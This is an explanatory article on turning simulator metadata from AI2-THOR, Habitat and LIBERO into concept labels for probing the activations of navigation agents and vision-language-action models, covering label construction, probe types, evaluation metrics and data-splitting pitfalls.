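# Using simulator metadata to interpret embodied AI agents

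## Embodied agents, simulators and the activations to be explained

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives an environment and acts in it through a physical or simulated body. Many such agents learn inside a simulator, a program that draws rooms and objects and computes how the agent's movements affect them. The simulator has to keep an exact record of the scene, including where every object is, how far each surface is from the camera and which object each pixel shows. Researchers call this record simulator metadata. The agent typically receives little of it. Its input is a camera image, sometimes with a depth image or a position reading.

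The record is also useful in interpretability research, the study of what neural networks compute internally. An agent's network turns inputs into actions through a long series of unlabelled intermediate numbers, called activations. A researcher with the simulator's record can look up whether the target was in view at a given moment, then test whether the activations from that moment carry the same information. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) took this approach with a method called iSEE in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* They note that some earlier methods for image classifiers needed pixel-level annotation for every new concept, but a simulator already has the annotations.

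Developers built the simulators for other reasons. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) list several in *Habitat*: a physical robot can't practise faster than real time, a badly trained one can hurt people or itself, and rare situations are hard to reproduce. Roboticists have long distrusted simulation. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) quote the line "Simulations are doomed to succeed" and accept that the scepticism is fair, but still recommend simulators because they make experiments reproducible.

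### One time step in a simulated kitchen

Suppose an agent's goal is to find a bowl in AI2-THOR, a simulator with near photo-realistic rooms that runs on the Unity game engine (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017). The agent follows the design that Dwivedi and colleagues studied.

The game engine renders the kitchen as seen from the agent's camera and sends the image to a Python program, along with metadata on the state of the agent and the objects around it. The agent's network receives the image but not the metadata, which the researcher saves to files.

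Inside the network, a visual encoder condenses the image into a shorter list of numbers, and a goal embedding turns the category "bowl" into another list. Both lists enter a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer that combines new input with its own output from the previous step. The GRU produces the agent's hidden state, the 512 activations that carry its memory. iSEE examines this hidden state. A final linear layer converts it into a probability for each available action, and the program uses those probabilities to pick an action.

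The action goes back to the simulator as one line of code, such as `event = controller.step("MoveAhead")` in Ai2's documentation for AI2-THOR. The engine tries to carry out the action, but the agent can't pass through a table that blocks its way. The engine then produces a new image and new metadata, and waits for the next command. This pause helps the researcher because the activations and metadata then describe the same instant.

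In symbols, let *s*ₜ be the full state of the scene at step *t*, *o*ₜ the observation the agent receives, *g* the goal, *h*ₜ the hidden state and *a*ₜ the action. One step is then:

- *o*ₜ = the sensor readings produced from *s*ₜ
- *h*ₜ = *f*(*o*ₜ, *g*, *h*ₜ₋₁)
- *a*ₜ drawn from π(· | *h*ₜ)
- *s*ₜ₊₁ = the simulator's update of *s*ₜ after *a*ₜ

The policy, π, is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what the agent has received so far, though people also use "policy" loosely for the whole trained network. A rollout is one run of the loop from a starting position until the agent stops or runs out of steps. Unlike a stack of photographs, the images in a rollout depend on the agent's earlier actions, so an agent that turns left at the door never collects data about the room on the right.

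### Agents with a recurrent memory

A camera shows only part of a building, so a navigation agent needs some way to retain what it has passed. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, isolated this need by taking the camera away altogether. Their agents receive the goal's coordinates and a reading of their own movement, and nothing else. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design similar in purpose to the GRU, updates two sets of numbers at each step:

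(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ) = LSTM(*o*ₜ, (*h*ₜ₋₁, *c*ₜ₋₁))

When the researchers restricted this memory to a single step, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average, so the hidden state must hold something useful about a long stretch of the route. Nobody specified what information it should hold. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward strengthens some behaviours over others, and they were rewarded only for progress towards the goal and arrival at it.

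Dwivedi and colleagues also had a more practical reason to examine the recurrent layer rather than the visual encoder. Some of their agents use an encoder whose weights stay frozen throughout navigation training, so anything these agents learned from moving around rooms must be downstream of the encoder.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on nearly one million real-world robot demonstrations. A typical instruction in the experiments is to pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin and place it on the plate. At each time step, OpenVLA takes the current image and the instruction and returns seven numbers, which specify how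 the gripper should move and turn and whether it should open or close.

The central component of OpenVLA is Llama 2, a language model with 32 sequential layers. Lu and colleagues extract a vector of 4,096 numbers from each layer and another from the initial embedding of the input. These 33 vectors contain 135,168 numbers per time step, compared with 512 in the GRU. The same concept could in principle appear in many of these layers.

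At each step, OpenVLA receives the current image and the instruction but no hidden state from the previous step, so its information about the present scene has to come from those two inputs. Researchers can study what a recurrent navigation agent retains about a room it left two minutes ago, but for OpenVLA the main question is what it extracts from the current frame.

In the literature, agents with memory usually navigate and VLAs usually move objects, but there are exceptions. *Uni-NaVid* (2024) is a VLA that navigates from video, and in *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM, among other networks, for tabletop manipulation.

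### PointNav, ObjectNav and how researchers score them

The navigation studies use two tasks that Anderson and colleagues helped to standardise. In PointNav, the goal is a coordinate, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. In ObjectNav, the goal is any object of a named type, such as a refrigerator. ObjectNav is more demanding because the agent needs some prior knowledge of what a refrigerator looks like and where people tend to put one.

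In both tasks the agent must issue a stop action to finish, so passing the goal without stopping does not count. The success rate is the fraction of rollouts in which the agent stops in an acceptable place, and papers differ on what is acceptable. For PointNav, Anderson and colleagues suggest a threshold of twice the agent's body width (0.4 metres for their standard agent), while Wijmans and colleagues require 0.2 metres. For ObjectNav, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the agent stop within about 1 metre of the object's surface, at a spot where its body fits and from which the object is visible. It also describes a more lenient version, in which the object counts as visible if the agent could see it by adjusting its camera.

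Success rate ignores how long the agent took to get there. Success weighted by path length (SPL) corrects for this. Over *N* rollouts,

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where *S*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Here are four invented rollouts:

| Rollout | Shortest path | Path taken | Success | Contribution |
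|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m | 5 m | yes | 1.00 |
| B | 6 m | 8 m | yes | 0.75 |
| C | 3 m | 12 m | yes | 0.25 |
| D | 7 m | 7 m | no | 0.00 |

The success rate is 3/4, or 0.75. The SPL is (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.50.

Real agents can also have similar success rates but different SPLs. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues reached the goal in 95.1% of rollouts, and an agent with a depth camera, which had trained on a larger set of buildings, did so in 94.0%. The blind agents took longer paths, so their SPL was 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for the agent with the camera.

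The scores also indicate how capable the agent behind an interpretability result is. In the iSEE study, the better PointNav agent succeeded in 92.5% of rollouts with an SPL of 0.755, while the better ObjectNav agent succeeded in 45.8% with an SPL of 0.23. Findings about that ObjectNav agent's internal features therefore describe a system that fails in most rollouts.

SPL has known defects. Batra and colleagues point out that an agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the threshold scores zero, the same as one that never moved, and that turning on the spot does not lower the score. SPL has a more serious problem in ObjectNav, because it compares the agent's path with the shortest path to an object whose location the agent still has to discover. *StopWatch* (2026) raises this objection and reports an additional score that replaces the shortest path with the distance an expert explorer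 travels on the same task. The shortest path is itself simulator metadata, so researchers were grading agents with facts hidden from those agents well before they used such facts to study activations.

### What AI2-THOR, Habitat and LIBERO record

AI2-THOR's metadata is strongest on objects and their condition, such as whether a microwave is open or a loaf is sliced. Later versions added properties such as temperature and mass. According to Ai2, the simulator can also output depth images, the direction each surface faces, and segmentation images that mark which pixels belong to which object or object type. Artists modelled the rooms by hand.

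Habitat, the simulator of Savva and colleagues, mostly uses three-dimensional scans of real buildings. It can render a colour image, a depth image and a mask of object identities in a single pass, and it exceeds 10,000 frames per second on one graphics processor when several copies run at once. It also models contact with walls in some detail, so an agent that commands a move of 0.25 metres may slide along an obstacle and end up somewhere else. Collisions are therefore worth looking for in an agent's activations.

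LIBERO is a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions, which Liu and colleagues built on the robot simulator Robosuite. Each task defines its goal as a list of logical statements, such as *Open(X)* or *On(A, B)*, and the simulation ends once all of them are true. The software can therefore already check whether the bowl is on the plate. One group of ten tasks, LIBERO-Spatial, places two identical bowls in the scene and distinguishes the right one only by its position, so a robot that merely recognises bowls will not reliably pick the correct one. Liu and colleagues also supply 50 demonstrations per task, recorded by people steering the robot remotely.

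All three remain available in 2026, though their upkeep varies and their news pages are a poor guide to it. AI Habitat's home page still advertises a 2023 competition, but the download page for its *habitat-sim* lists an automatic build dated 27 February 2026, and the aggregator OpenTrain recorded a change to the code on 21 July 2026. For AI2-THOR, the newest update on the Ai2 project site dates from February 2022. Ai2 now refers to the AI2-THOR family as past work and has reused its object models in MolmoSpaces, a 2026 platform with more than 230,000 indoor scenes. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and software, maintains a modified copy of the original LIBERO code from Liu and colleagues and documents all 130 tasks on its *LIBERO* page. The original still runs, but it depends on old versions of other software, so RoboVerse, a robot-learning platform that imports it, has to install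 it in a separate environment.

### Facts the agent never receives

The method relies on the difference between *s*ₜ, the whole state of the scene, which a researcher can read, and *o*ₜ, the agent's view through a sensor. Ai2 says the pipeline for its 2026 robot manipulation training data can output depth and "privileged simulator metadata", but the robots train on colour images. If the activations of an agent trained this way contain the distance to a cup, the network must have computed that distance from colour images, since no sensor supplied it.

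Whether a fact is hidden depends on the agent, so this needs checking for each one. The PointNav agents in the iSEE study receive the target's distance and direction as input, so finding those quantities in the GRU shows only that the network has retained them. The ObjectNav agents in the same study don't receive this input, so finding the same quantities in their GRU would be evidence that the agents had inferred them.

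Once a researcher has picked a concept and computed its correct value, the ground-truth label, at every step of many rollouts, they can test whether the concept is decodable. They freeze the agent's network, train a probe (a small separate model) to predict the label from the activations, and test the probe on rollouts it was not trained on.

Another question is where the network encodes the concept. It might be in a few of the GRU's 512 units, at a particular depth in OpenVLA's stack, or spread across so many units that no short list captures it.

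Information that can be decoded from an agent's activations may not affect its behaviour. A camera image contains a great deal that is irrelevant to the task, and a network may pass some of it along without any effect on its actions. For example, an agent's activations might reveal the colour of the kitchen walls even though the agent would take the same route to the bowl whatever the colour. Showing that a unit matters to the probe doesn't show that it affects behaviour either, because the probe is a separate model that the agent doesn't use. Dwivedi and colleagues make this point about their own measure of unit importance. To test for an effect on behaviour, they replaced the output of selected units with a constant, ran the agent again, and compared its success rate, SPL and rollout length with the results of doing the same to randomly chosen units.

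## How simulator records become concept labels

A simulator computes an image from a list of objects, with their shapes and positions, so it can determine which pixels show a bowl without examining the finished image. With a photograph, someone has to look at the image and decide.

### What a renderer needs to draw a frame

To colour a pixel, the rendering software must find which surface the camera would see there. Several surfaces may lie along the same line of sight, so the software keeps a depth buffer, an array that holds the depth of the nearest surface found so far at each pixel. A new surface replaces the old one only if it is nearer. Many game engines also keep other per-pixel arrays. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) describes a common design in which the engine writes depth, surface direction and reflectance into separate buffers and adds the lighting last.

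The raw numbers in a depth buffer are usually not metres. In a common set-up, where *n* and *f* are the nearest and farthest distances the camera can draw, an entry *d* between 0 and 1 corresponds to a depth of

*z* = *n* · *f* / (*f* − *d* · (*f* − *n*))

With *n* = 0.1 m and *f* = 10 m, an entry of 0.90 means 0.92 metres and 0.99 means 5.03 metres. If a researcher skips the conversion, all distances from 0.92 to 10 metres fall in the last tenth of the label's scale. Many simulators do the conversion themselves, but their units vary. AI2-THOR now gives depth in metres, while Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) documentation for an older version specifies millimetres with a maximum of 5 metres.

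A simulator can identify the object at each pixel by rendering the scene a second time with the lighting off and one flat colour per object, then using a lookup table to match colours to objects. In MuJoCo, the physics simulator that LIBERO runs on, the segmentation output stores the ID of the piece of geometry visible at each pixel, or −1 for background. Some simulators also offer a coarser image that marks only categories, and Stanford's documentation for the simulator OmniGibson lists both kinds. In LIBERO-Spatial, category labels alone can't distinguish the two identical bowls, which are separate instances of the same category.

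A simulator needs the position and rotation of every object, together called its pose, to calculate physics. The Allen Institute for AI's *environment state*, a page of the AI2-THOR documentation, lists these along with which objects each container holds and whether the last action succeeded. If the agent tries to walk into a wall, the action fails and the simulator records the failure, which gives the researcher a collision label without extra work.

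AI2-THOR computes the map of reachable positions only when a researcher requests it. The program lays a grid over the floor and runs a breadth-first search. It checks which neighbouring grid points the agent could stand on, then checks the neighbours of those, and stops when it finds no new ones. It returns the reachable positions as a list of coordinates.

| Record | What it holds | A concept it can label |
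|---|---|---|
| Depth image | Distance to the surface at each pixel | How near the closest obstacle in view is |
| Instance segmentation | An object ID at each pixel | How much of the image the target covers |
| Poses | Position and rotation of agent and objects | Distance and bearing to the target |
| Reachable positions | Grid points where the agent can stand | Whether the floor to the left is free |

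These records are exact about geometry, but people have to supply the names. Richter and colleagues extracted labels from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* without access to its source code. They intercepted the commands that the game sent to the graphics hardware and used them to identify the shape, texture and shading program that produced each pixel. A person still had to click on a patch and call it "sidewalk", though the software copied that name to matching patches in the rest of the images. Labeling 25,000 images this way took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds each. Annotators who traced outlines by hand had needed 60 minutes per image for one street-scene dataset and 90 for another. Richter and colleagues estimate that tracing their own set by hand would have taken at least 12 person-years.

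The artists who modelled AI2-THOR's rooms knew what each object was, but the scanned buildings that Habitat can load had to be labelled afterwards by annotators. *Shooting Labels* (2019), which presents a virtual-reality tool for labelling scans, shows errors in the labels of one such collection, Matterport3D, including a table marked as "furniture" and windows marked as "table". A probe trained on category labels from scans like these inherits the errors, even where the depth image of the same surfaces is exact.

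### Concept labels for photographs

Before interpretability researchers used simulators, they worked mostly on image classifiers and relied on human annotation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single units in these classifiers respond to concepts people can name. They merged five existing datasets into Broden, which covers more than a thousand concepts. Annotators had marked most of its objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel.

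The units they studied are convolutional, which means that each produces a small map of activations laid out over the image. For a unit *k*, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the dataset. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image and kept the region *M*ₖ above that level. Then they compared this region with the human outline *L*꜀ of a concept *c* by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers:

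IoU = Σ |*M*ₖ ∩ *L*꜀| / Σ |*M*ₖ ∪ *L*꜀|

The sums run over the images in the dataset. Suppose the unit's regions cover 900 pixels in total, the lamp outlines cover 600, and they share 100. The union is 1,400 pixels and the IoU is 0.071. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector when its score exceeded 0.04, so this one would count as a lamp detector.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises that threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples shown overlap by only about 30%. Bau and colleagues had reported that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. That is a fair defence of comparisons between networks, but a weaker defence of the claim that a particular unit detects lamps. The 2023 paper also points out that overlap does not show whether removing the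 unit would change how the network handles lamps.

Kim et al. (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaced outlines with example images in a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To study stripes, a researcher collects some images with stripes and some without, records the network's activations for each, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector *v*. The researcher then measures how sensitive the network's "zebra" score *h* is to a small step in that direction:

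*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*x*) · *v*

where the gradient ∇*h* is taken with respect to the activations for image *x*. A positive value means that more "stripes" in the activations would raise the zebra score. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages this number over all the images the network assigns to a class, then checks it against the result for random images with a *t*-test.

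TCAV made new concepts easier to define, because a user can supply examples after training without outlining anything in the images. Somebody still has to find those examples. A simulator removes that search, because every time step with the bowl in view is a positive example and every other step is a negative one. Network Dissection's overlap score is harder to apply to an agent's memory. A GRU unit produces one number per time step, with no map to lay over the image, so the label must also be a single value per step.

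### Distance, bearing and image area

Many labels of this kind need only two poses. In AI2-THOR the *y* axis points up, so positions on the floor have coordinates *x* and *z*. Let the agent stand at (*x*ₐ, *z*ₐ) and face an angle ψ, measured clockwise from the *z* axis, and let the target be at (*x*ₜ, *z*ₜ). The distance *R* and bearing θ are

*R* = √((*x*ₜ − *x*ₐ)² + (*z*ₜ − *z*ₐ)²)

θ = atan2(*x*ₜ − *x*ₐ, *z*ₜ − *z*ₐ) − ψ

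The atan2 function gives the target's direction on the floor plan, and subtracting the agent's heading ψ makes that direction relative to the agent. If an agent at (1.0, 2.0) faces 30° and a bowl is at (2.5, 4.0), the coordinate differences are 1.5 and 2.0 metres. The bowl is 2.5 metres away at 36.9° on the floor plan, which is 6.9° to the agent's right.

Distance can also be measured in other ways. The "distance" entry in AI2-THOR's object records runs from the camera to a point near the object's centre, so it includes height. If the bowl sits 0.6 metres below the camera, that entry is 2.57 metres. If a table stands in the way, the walking distance may be 4 metres. All of these distances are exact, but a paper that reports decoding "target distance" should specify which one it used. For bearings, 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Predicting the sine and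 cosine of the angle avoids this problem.

Dwivedi and colleagues computed the distance and bearing to the target and to the agent's starting point. They also recorded the agent's earlier poses and checked at each step whether it had been at this location before, whether it had faced the same way there, and whether its camera had the same tilt.

The share of the image that a target covers comes from the segmentation image. For an image of width *W* and height *H*,

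Area = (number of pixels with the target's ID) / (*W* · *H*)

AI2-THOR's default image is 300 by 300 pixels, or 90,000 in all. A bowl that covers 600 of those pixels takes up 0.67% of the image.

### Two meanings of "visible"

In AI2-THOR's metadata, an object counts as visible if some of it is in the frame, it lies within a set distance (1.5 metres by default), and a ray from the camera hits it before hitting anything else. Ai2 warns that an object beyond this distance can appear in the image and still be labelled "not visible". With the default setting, a bowl 2 metres away could cover 0.67% of the image and have a visibility label of 0.

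The visibility rule suits its original purpose, which is closer to checking whether the agent is near enough to interact with an object, but it is awkward for interpretability. An activation that tracks the visibility label for a bowl might track the bowl's appearance in the image, its nearness, or both. Dwivedi and colleagues kept the area label alongside the visibility label because an object can be in the frame but too far away for the agent to succeed.

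The documentation leaves some cases unclear. On one page, the 1.5 metres is measured from the vertical line through the agent's body, and on another it is measured from the camera. If the camera is 1.5 metres up, a bowl on the floor 1.2 metres in front of the agent is 1.2 metres from the body line but 1.92 metres from the camera, so it is within the limit under the first definition but not the second. The rule on obstruction is also unclear. Ai2 requires a clear ray from the camera, but its own example is a sponge behind shower glass, which the simulator records as visible even though the agent can't reach it. A researcher who depends on such cases has to test them in the simulator.

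The alternative is to set a threshold on area:

visible = 1 if Area ≥ τ, otherwise 0

This removes distance from the definition but requires choosing a threshold, τ. In a 90,000-pixel image, the bowl, which covers 600 pixels, counts as visible if τ is 0.1% (90 pixels) but not if τ is 1% (900 pixels). Whether a partly hidden object counts as visible then depends on how much of it shows, which seems reasonable, though 90 pixels of a bowl's rim may not be enough for anyone to recognise it.

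### Thirty-six labels for free floor

To test whether an agent represents obstacles, Dwivedi and colleagues drew three circles around it, with radii of 2, 4 and 6 grid steps. On AI2-THOR's default grid of 0.25 metres, these are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. They marked a point every 30° on each circle, starting straight ahead, which makes 12 points per circle and 36 in all. The point at radius *r* and angle φ from the agent's heading is

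*q* = (*x*ₐ + *r* sin(ψ + φ), *z*ₐ + *r* cos(ψ + φ))

and its label is 1 if the nearest reachable grid point is within gridSize/√2 of *q*, otherwise 0. In the data that Dwivedi and colleagues released, the label for the nearest point straight ahead has the name `reachable_R=2_theta=000`.

The tolerance follows from the shape of the grid. A point on open floor lies in a square with a grid point at each corner. It is farthest from the corners when it is at the centre, half a diagonal away:

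0.25 · √2 / 2 = 0.25 / √2 ≈ 0.177 m

Every point on open floor therefore passes. A smaller tolerance would wrongly reject some of them.

A few millimetres can still change the label. If the agent is on a grid point, facing along the grid, the point 0.5 metres away at 30° to its right is 0.25 metres to the side and 0.433 metres ahead. The nearest grid point, (0.25, 0.50), is 0.067 metres from there. If a chair occupies that grid point, the next nearest is (0.25, 0.25), which is 0.183 metres away. This exceeds the tolerance by about 6 millimetres, so the label is 0. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres, the label would be 1 in the same room.

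The search counts a location as reachable if the agent could get there by any route, so the label describes free floor at that location rather than a clear path straight to it. Suppose a kitchen island fills the space from 0.3 to 1.2 metres ahead, with free floor behind it. The labels straight ahead would be 0 at 0.5 metres, 0 at 1 metre and 1 at 1.5 metres, because the agent could walk round the island.

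Simulator records still greatly increase the number of labels. The training set of Dwivedi and colleagues has about 28,000 time steps with 36 reachability labels each, or roughly a million labels in total. Annotators could not have supplied these from the images because most of the labeled points lie outside the camera's view.

### From object poses to "the bowl is on the plate"

Concept labels for robot manipulation need to describe relations between objects. Lu and colleagues wrote detector functions, small programs that read the state of a LIBERO scene and return 1 or 0 for a statement such as on(bowl, plate). The relation "on" is called a predicate, and a predicate applied to particular objects is called an atom. Other predicates include "inside", "left-of", "behind" and "open". The predicates produce 224 atoms about objects at each time step when applied to all suitable combinations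 of objects. Another 12 atoms describe the action, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl.

A detector for "on" might work like this, with invented thresholds and heights measured upwards:

on(*A*, *B*) = 1 if *A* touches *B*, the centre of *A* is higher than the centre of *B*, and the two centres are less than 3 cm apart horizontally

Suppose the plate's centre is at (0.10, 0.20, 0.90) metres and the bowl's is at (0.12, 0.21, 0.93). The horizontal offset is √(0.02² + 0.01²), or 2.2 cm, so on(bowl, plate) is 1 if they touch. A stricter limit of 2 cm would make it 0. If the gripper holds the bowl just above the plate, the contact condition fails and the label is 0, even though a person looking at the camera image might well say the bowl was on the plate.

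Lu and colleagues show how the atoms change over one rollout. At the start, the bowl is on the table and should-move-towards(bowl) is true. When the gripper closes, grasped(bowl) becomes true. As the bowl rises, on-table(bowl) turns false, and by then the subgoal has switched to the plate. In the last frame, on(bowl, plate) is true while grasped(bowl) is still true, because the robot has not let go.

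Unlike the other atoms, should-move-towards(bowl) depends on the researchers' own account of the task, in which the robot fetches the bowl and then heads for the plate. The detector has to include this account because no object in the scene has a property that marks it as the one to approach next. If a probe can predict this atom, the network contains information about the stage of the task, which may or may not amount to a goal.

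Lu and colleagues pair each activation vector with the labels from the same time step. In AI2-THOR, it is easy to misalign them by one time step because the simulator returns its record after an action. That record describes the scene in the new image, so it belongs with the activations the network computes from that image. Whether the network's next action succeeds appears only in the following record.

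Lu and colleagues dropped atoms that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames, since a probe could score well on these by always giving the same answer.

### Facts the agent could not have observed

A simulator can fill in every label at every step, even when the agent has not observed enough to know the answer. At the start of an ObjectNav rollout, the bowl may be behind a wall, but the record still contains its distance to the centimetre. If a probe fails to recover that distance from the hidden state, the failure is not evidence about the agent's abilities, because the agent has not yet received the information. A low average score over a whole rollout can hide good performance after the bowl came into view.

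One remedy is to compute a further label for whether the target has appeared yet:

seenₜ = 1 if Area > 0 at step *t* or at any earlier step

The researcher can then score distance separately on steps where this value is 1. An agent with memory could still know the bowl's location after turning away from it, so its evaluation should include steps where the bowl is out of view. For OpenVLA, which has no such memory, it makes sense to score only objects in the current frame. A probe may do better than chance even on unseen objects because bowls tend to be in certain parts of kitchens, so researchers need control baselines to separate such guesses from perception.

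### Depth as an input and depth as a label

Researchers can give an agent the simulator's depth array or withhold it, often by changing a setting. In ManiSkill, another robot simulator, they can choose whether observations include privileged information such as object poses, and depth is one of the available camera outputs. Two agents could therefore train in identical scenes, one with depth and the other with only colour images. A depth probe would then test what the first agent had retained from its sensor and what the second had inferred from colour.

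In *Relational Spatial Alignment for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LIBERO-Probing, a set of withheld labels for VLAs. They re-rendered recorded demonstrations of every LIBERO task from two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist. For each view they saved the colour image, a depth map in metres and an object ID for every pixel. They also computed up to 32 pairs of matching points per frame. To find each match, they used a pixel's depth and the camera's pose to place the pixel in three-dimensional space, then calculated where the other camera would see it.

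Researchers' labeling choices limit what a probe can find. Zhu and colleagues merged the robot's body and the background into a single class and kept 51 classes for the objects, so their segmentation labels can't show whether a model distinguishes its gripper from the table.

Zhu and colleagues also separate VLAs that take depth maps or point clouds as input from those that use colour images alone. Developers trained some of the colour-only models to imitate the internal features of a second network that specialises in three-dimensional structure. These models never receive a depth map while controlling the robot, but their training pushed them towards representing depth. Decoding depth from their activations is good evidence that this training worked, but much weaker evidence that a model comes to represent depth just by learning to act. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect.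 A navigation agent rewarded for each metre of progress never receives the remaining distance through a sensor, but the simulator uses that distance at every step to compute the reward.

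## Training a probe and ruling out false positives

Training a probe is quick once the labels exist. Dwivedi and colleagues trained and evaluated theirs in 8 seconds on one graphics card. Most of the effort goes into checking whether a good score has a trivial explanation, such as a label that almost never changes or a test frame that nearly duplicates a training frame.

### The procedure

1. Run the agent and save its activations *h*ₜ and the label *y*ₜ from the same time step, at every step.
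2. Divide the rollouts into training, validation and test groups, keeping all the frames of a rollout together.
3. Freeze the agent's network and train the probe on the training group to predict *y*ₜ from *h*ₜ.
4. Use the validation group to choose the probe's settings, such as its size and when to stop training.
5. Score the probe on the test group.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with control baselines and compare the scores.

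The network has to stay frozen during step 3 because it could otherwise learn the concept from the labels. The probe would then detect a concept that step 3 itself had added to the network.

The simplest common choice is a linear probe, which Lu and colleagues used on OpenVLA:

*ŷ* = σ(*Wh* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

*W* holds one weight per activation for each label, *b* is an offset, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a single label and a 512-unit GRU, the probe has 513 adjustable numbers. Training reduces the binary cross-entropy, averaged over *N* frames:

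*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)]

If the bowl is on the plate and the probe outputs 0.9, that frame adds 0.105 to the sum. If it outputs 0.1, the frame adds 2.303, so confident mistakes increase the sum sharply. For a continuous label such as distance, researchers usually drop σ and minimise the mean squared error instead.

Even a linear probe can memorise its training frames. OpenVLA has 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe on one layer can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 frames, including a random one. A high score on the training frames is therefore almost no evidence that the layer encodes the label.

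### Linear probes, trees and small networks

Dwivedi and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, with a separate model for each concept. A decision tree splits the data by thresholds on individual units, such as "unit 10 above 0.3 and unit 402 below 0". Boosting adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Another option is a small neural network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), with one or two hidden layers between the activations and the prediction.

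These models can decode information that a linear probe can't. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the target is in view exactly when the units agree. No straight line separates the two cases, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a tree with two levels of thresholds can classify all four.

If a concept is a weighted sum of small contributions from hundreds of units, a linear probe can represent it directly, but a tree has to approximate it with many one-unit thresholds. Researchers can therefore learn more about how the units encode a concept by comparing the scores of both probes than by using either alone.

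Depth and segmentation need a different arrangement, because their labels have a value at every pixel. Many image encoders divide the picture into square patches and compute a vector for each. A per-patch probe applies the same weights to every patch *p*:

*ŷ*ₜ,ₚ = *Wh*ₜ,ₚ + *b*

An encoder that cuts a 224-by-224 image into 14-pixel squares has 256 patches, so each frame supplies 256 training pairs. The label might be the median depth within the patch, or the object that covers most of it. Per-patch probes need an extra baseline, because low patches usually show nearby floor and high ones show distant walls. For depth, this baseline predicts the average training depth at each patch position, which may already be fairly accurate without any activations.

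A GRU or LSTM has no patches. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder that expands an LSTM's state through a stack of layers into a floor map, a 96-by-96 grid of free and blocked cells. The decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe and can learn what buildings usually look like. They acknowledge that this general knowledge contributed to the predictions for places the agent had not visited, and they gave the same decoder an untrained agent's memory for comparison.

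### Scores that mislead

Suppose the target is visible in 50 of 1,000 test frames. A probe that always outputs "not visible" is 95% accurate without using the activations.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) shows this. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive frame higher than a random negative one, counting ties as half. The constant probe ties on all 47,500 pairs, so its AUC is 0.5.

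Suppose a probe detects 40 of the 50 positive frames but also outputs "yes" on 95 of the 950 negative ones. Its accuracy is 89.5%, which is worse than always outputting "no". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two classes, is 85%, compared with 50% for the constant probe, so it clearly has some information about the target. However, only 40 of its 135 "yes" outputs are correct, which would matter if it were used as an alarm.

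Lu and colleagues report only accuracy, averaged over the atoms of each predicate. An atom that is true in 2% of frames passes their filter for near-constant labels, yet a probe that always predicts "false" would be about 98% accurate on it. Their accuracies are above 90% at most layers, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how often each atom is true. Accuracy was markedly lower at OpenVLA's initial embedding, which is better evidence that the probes do more than give a constant answer, since a constant answer would have been equally accurate at every layer. Wijmans and colleagues compare their collision probe with random guessing at 50%, but the fairer baseline is the share of steps in the more common class.

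For continuous labels, Dwivedi and colleagues report the correlation between predicted and true values. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset, so it can miss errors that mean absolute error would measure. For example, a probe that outputs half the true distance plus 2 metres has a correlation of 1, although it predicts 2.5 metres when the target is 1 metre away and 5 metres when it is 6 metres away.

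IoU, the overlap score from Network Dissection, is also common for maps and segmentation, and it can disagree with balanced accuracy. In a map of 100 cells where 40 are free floor, a decoder that marks every cell as free has an IoU of 0.40 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. A decoder that finds 22 of the free cells and wrongly marks 18 others as free has a lower IoU (22/58, or 0.38) but a higher balanced accuracy (62.5%). Wijmans and colleagues found such a disagreement with agents that had a depth camera. The untrained agent's memory gave better maps than the trained agent's by IoU (42.9% against 40.1%) but worse maps by balanced accuracy (53.1% against 61.8%). They concluded that the experiment was inconclusive, which seems right.

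### Splitting by rollout and by scene

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a researcher puts a random 80% of frames in the training set, about 96% of test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour there (1 − 0.2²). When the agent moves 0.25 metres per step, copying that neighbour's distance label gives an error of at most 0.25 metres. A probe that recognises near-duplicates could therefore score very well without learning anything general about distance.

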